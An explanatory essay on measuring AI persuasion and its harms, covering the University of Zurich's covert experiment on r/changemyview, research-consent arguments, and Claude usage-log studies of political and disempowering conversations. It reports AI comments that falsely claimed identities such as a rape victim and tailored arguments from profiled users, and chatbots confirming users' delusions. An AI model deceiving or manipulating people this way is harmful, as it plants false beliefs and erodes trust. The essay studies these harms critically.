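Low dropout helps keep groups comparable. In the personalisation trial, about 10% of participants dropped out, with no detectable difference between groups, but that figure excludes people who never started. Of the 1,381 people who completed the initial survey, 72% finished all five sessions, although the researchers had excluded some of the others for inattention. Participants earned $20 an hour plus $4 for finishing, and received daily reminders.

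Payment and reminders may also keep people in conversations they would otherwise abandon. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. That follow-up was much longer than any of the trials, but a trial that requires daily use cannot show how many people would otherwise stop.

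Researchers can also ask people what they did after a conversation. In a 2025 study that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, Luettgau and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. These people were making decisions about their own lives, unlike volunteers who act out a medical case. But the results are self-reported, and someone who followed advice to see a doctor may have planned to go anyway.

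### The Reddit experiment

Participants who do not know about an experiment cannot try to please the researchers. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran such an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts.

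The researchers told the forum's moderators about this in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members in late April. The moderators' statement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), quotes the researchers' explanation. The researchers said that they had tested persuasion in an ethical setting, since people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but considered the study important enough to justify it, "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

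Some of the AI's comments claimed invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a language model read the earlier posts of the people the AI replied to and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the AI could adapt its arguments.

According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked, and that members did not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". They filed a complaint and asked the university to apologise and to advise against publication.

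The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But it said it could not legally prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025).

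Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, argued that the harm went beyond individuals, because members might no longer trust that they were debating with people.

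PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the best-known result, that the AI's posts were three to six times as persuasive as people's. The researchers had shared a draft of their findings but had withdrawn public access to it by 30 April 2025.

### Do people have to be unaware?

The argument for covert research is that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, that the difference is large enough to change the conclusion, and that no honest design avoids it. The effect of forewarning shows that the first two claims can be true.

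The third step is the weak one. In the eight-week field experiment described earlier, participants agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but were not told its subject or when it would come up. A forum could similarly ask its members to agree to unannounced experiments during the next year. Members would then have a choice, although those who agreed would differ from those who refused and might become more suspicious.

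The moderators also proposed doing what OpenAI had done, which was to test its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without posting anything there. This avoids experimenting on the members, but it can't measure whether a reply changes the original poster's mind, because the poster never sees it.

The setting of a covert study can still affect its results. Members of r/changemyview award a "delta", a public mark of credit, to comments that change their view. The forum exists to encourage this, and a member who asks for counterarguments but never concedes anything may look unreasonable. Members could therefore award deltas partly out of courtesy, much as a study participant might move a slider to be polite, even though no researcher is visible. People who invite others to change their minds may also be easier to persuade than most.

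The researchers had little control over who read the comments. A member might never open an AI's reply, or might read it alongside 20 human ones and change their mind because of the combination. Thousands of people might have read the reply silently, but the researchers could detect an effect only through visible reactions. Reddit removed some of the AI accounts during the study, and other members may have been using AI themselves.

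The AI's replies are also hard to compare with people's. Human members choose which posts to answer, and some write only a sentence. The AI could falsely claim to have survived a rape when that suited the argument, which an honest member would not do. A higher success rate might therefore reflect false testimony instead of better reasoning, though it would still help predict what dishonest bots could do.

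Field experiments on social media can be much more tightly controlled. Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, used Meta's testing tools to vary which comments appeared under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts. The tools randomly assigned a million US users to one of four conditions. The experiment did not study AI persuasion, but it shows that working with a platform's tools lets researchers decide who sees what.

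Control of this kind does not answer the objection that participants did not consent. People who don't know about an experiment cannot refuse, withdraw their data or avoid a subject that distresses them, and the researchers cannot be sure of reaching them afterwards to correct false claims. The Zurich researchers could reasonably say that forum members had asked for counterarguments, but the forum had promised that these would come from humans.

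Covert research can also undermine later covert studies. Once forum members learn that some of their opponents were bots, they may suspect every unfamiliar account, so participants in the next covert experiment there would already be on their guard.

### What usage logs count

Usage logs record what people did when no researcher had given them a task. Anthropic has its model Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each, so researchers can count kinds of conversation without reading them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) applied this method to 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September.

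| Kind of conversation | Share | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,400 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,300 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

Even a sample this large contains few of the rarest requests. It has only 25 requests for voting advice, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 0.006% to 0.015% for their true share.

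Estimates for the broader categories depend more on how the categories are defined than on chance. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a different set of Anthropic's data and found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of Anthropic's figure. The data came from different months, but much of the gap probably exists because Anthropic's category included public policy and social issues.

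Usage also depends on the date. In states with primary elections in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20%, according to Free Systems. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was about ten times as high as in September. Applying the September figure to the whole campaign would underestimate this use on the days when persuasion might matter most.

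Logs can also show how often people have conversations that might harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with the potential for what they call disempowerment, which means giving users false beliefs, replacing their own values or leading them to act against those values.

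The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, for example when the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

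Counting something this rare is hard for an automated classifier. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still confuse "severe" with "moderate". If it wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would amount to 0.05% of conversations, about two-thirds of the reported total. The system can also miss cases, since its first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on.

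Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what users believed before the conversation or did after it. They also found signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way they seemed to regret, such as sending an AI-written message to a former partner. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

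A usage log does not show what would have happened without the AI. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot agrees, and he sends them a threatening letter. He already held the belief when he opened the chat, and he might have found encouragement on a forum or written the letter anyway. In many of the worst conversations, users arrived with a suspicion and asked the AI to confirm it. The chatbot may have made these people worse, but to establish that, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who received a different answer.

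Users' approval cannot replace this comparison, because in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more positive ratings than average to those with at least a moderate risk.

A company's usage logs cover only its own customers, and the company has an interest in what they show. *Enabling independent research*, from Anthropic, describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions and each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. Outside teams can count things a company might prefer to ignore, though they still depend on the company for the data.

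### Combining a frequency with an effect

Logs can supply the first number in the product of reach and effect described earlier, and experiments can supply the second.

The first step is to convert the share of conversations into a share of users. Suppose each user has 100 conversations during a campaign, 0.01% of all conversations ask for voting advice, and nobody asks twice. Then 1% of users ask. If an experiment finds that such a conversation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a particular candidate, the average effect across all users is 0.1 points, or one vote per thousand users. This assumes that the chatbot favours the same candidate every time. If it pushed half of the users who ask towards one candidate and half towards another, the effects would roughly cancel out.

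The product is unreliable because of the assumption noted earlier, that people who choose a conversation respond like study participants. The correct formula has another term:

**average effect = (average reach × average effect if everyone had the conversation) + covariance of reach and effect**

The covariance is positive if the people most likely to have the conversation are also the easiest to persuade, and negative if they are the hardest. In an invented example of each case, 10% of users choose to discuss an election with a chatbot and the rest never do.

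| | Those who choose it are hard to persuade | Those who choose it are easy to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 10% who choose the conversation | 1 point | 10 points |
| Effect on the other 90%, if assigned to it | 10 points | 1 point |
| Average found by an experiment on everyone | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Frequency × experimental effect | 0.91 points | 0.19 points |
| True average effect | 0.1 points | 1 point |

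The simple product is about nine times too high in the first case and about five times too low in the second. Neither the logs nor the experiment reveals the error, because logs do not measure effects and an experiment that assigns conversations does not record who would have chosen them.

Both cases are plausible. People who raise politics with a chatbot may be the most politically engaged, whose attitudes, Velez and colleagues note, tend to be the hardest to change. But a reader commenting on Free Systems suggested that voters ask about things they are unsure of and may therefore respond more strongly. Usage before the midterms gives this some support. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often know little. The covariance could therefore be negative for a famous candidate and positive for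 an obscure judge.

The situation in the log also has to match the one in the experiment, as the gap between brief covert mentions and an openly persuasive conversation showed. A log category such as "elections or voting" is too broad because it includes people asking where to register, and the results of an experiment on ten-minute political arguments barely apply to them.

Researchers could estimate how political conversations affect the people who would choose them by asking participants which of several conversations they would choose, then assigning conversations at random. They would then multiply the effect among participants who said they would choose politics by the frequency of political conversations in the logs. Stated choices may not match real ones, but this design keeps people who would never discuss politics from dominating the estimate.

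Researchers have measured how often disempowerment occurs, but they cannot ethically run the most direct experiment, which would be to have a chatbot confirm some people's delusions. With users' consent, a company could instead randomly assign some of them a version that challenges such beliefs more carefully than the current one, and later ask everyone what they believe and what they have done. Nobody would receive a worse chatbot than usual, and the difference between the groups would show how much harm the new version prevented.
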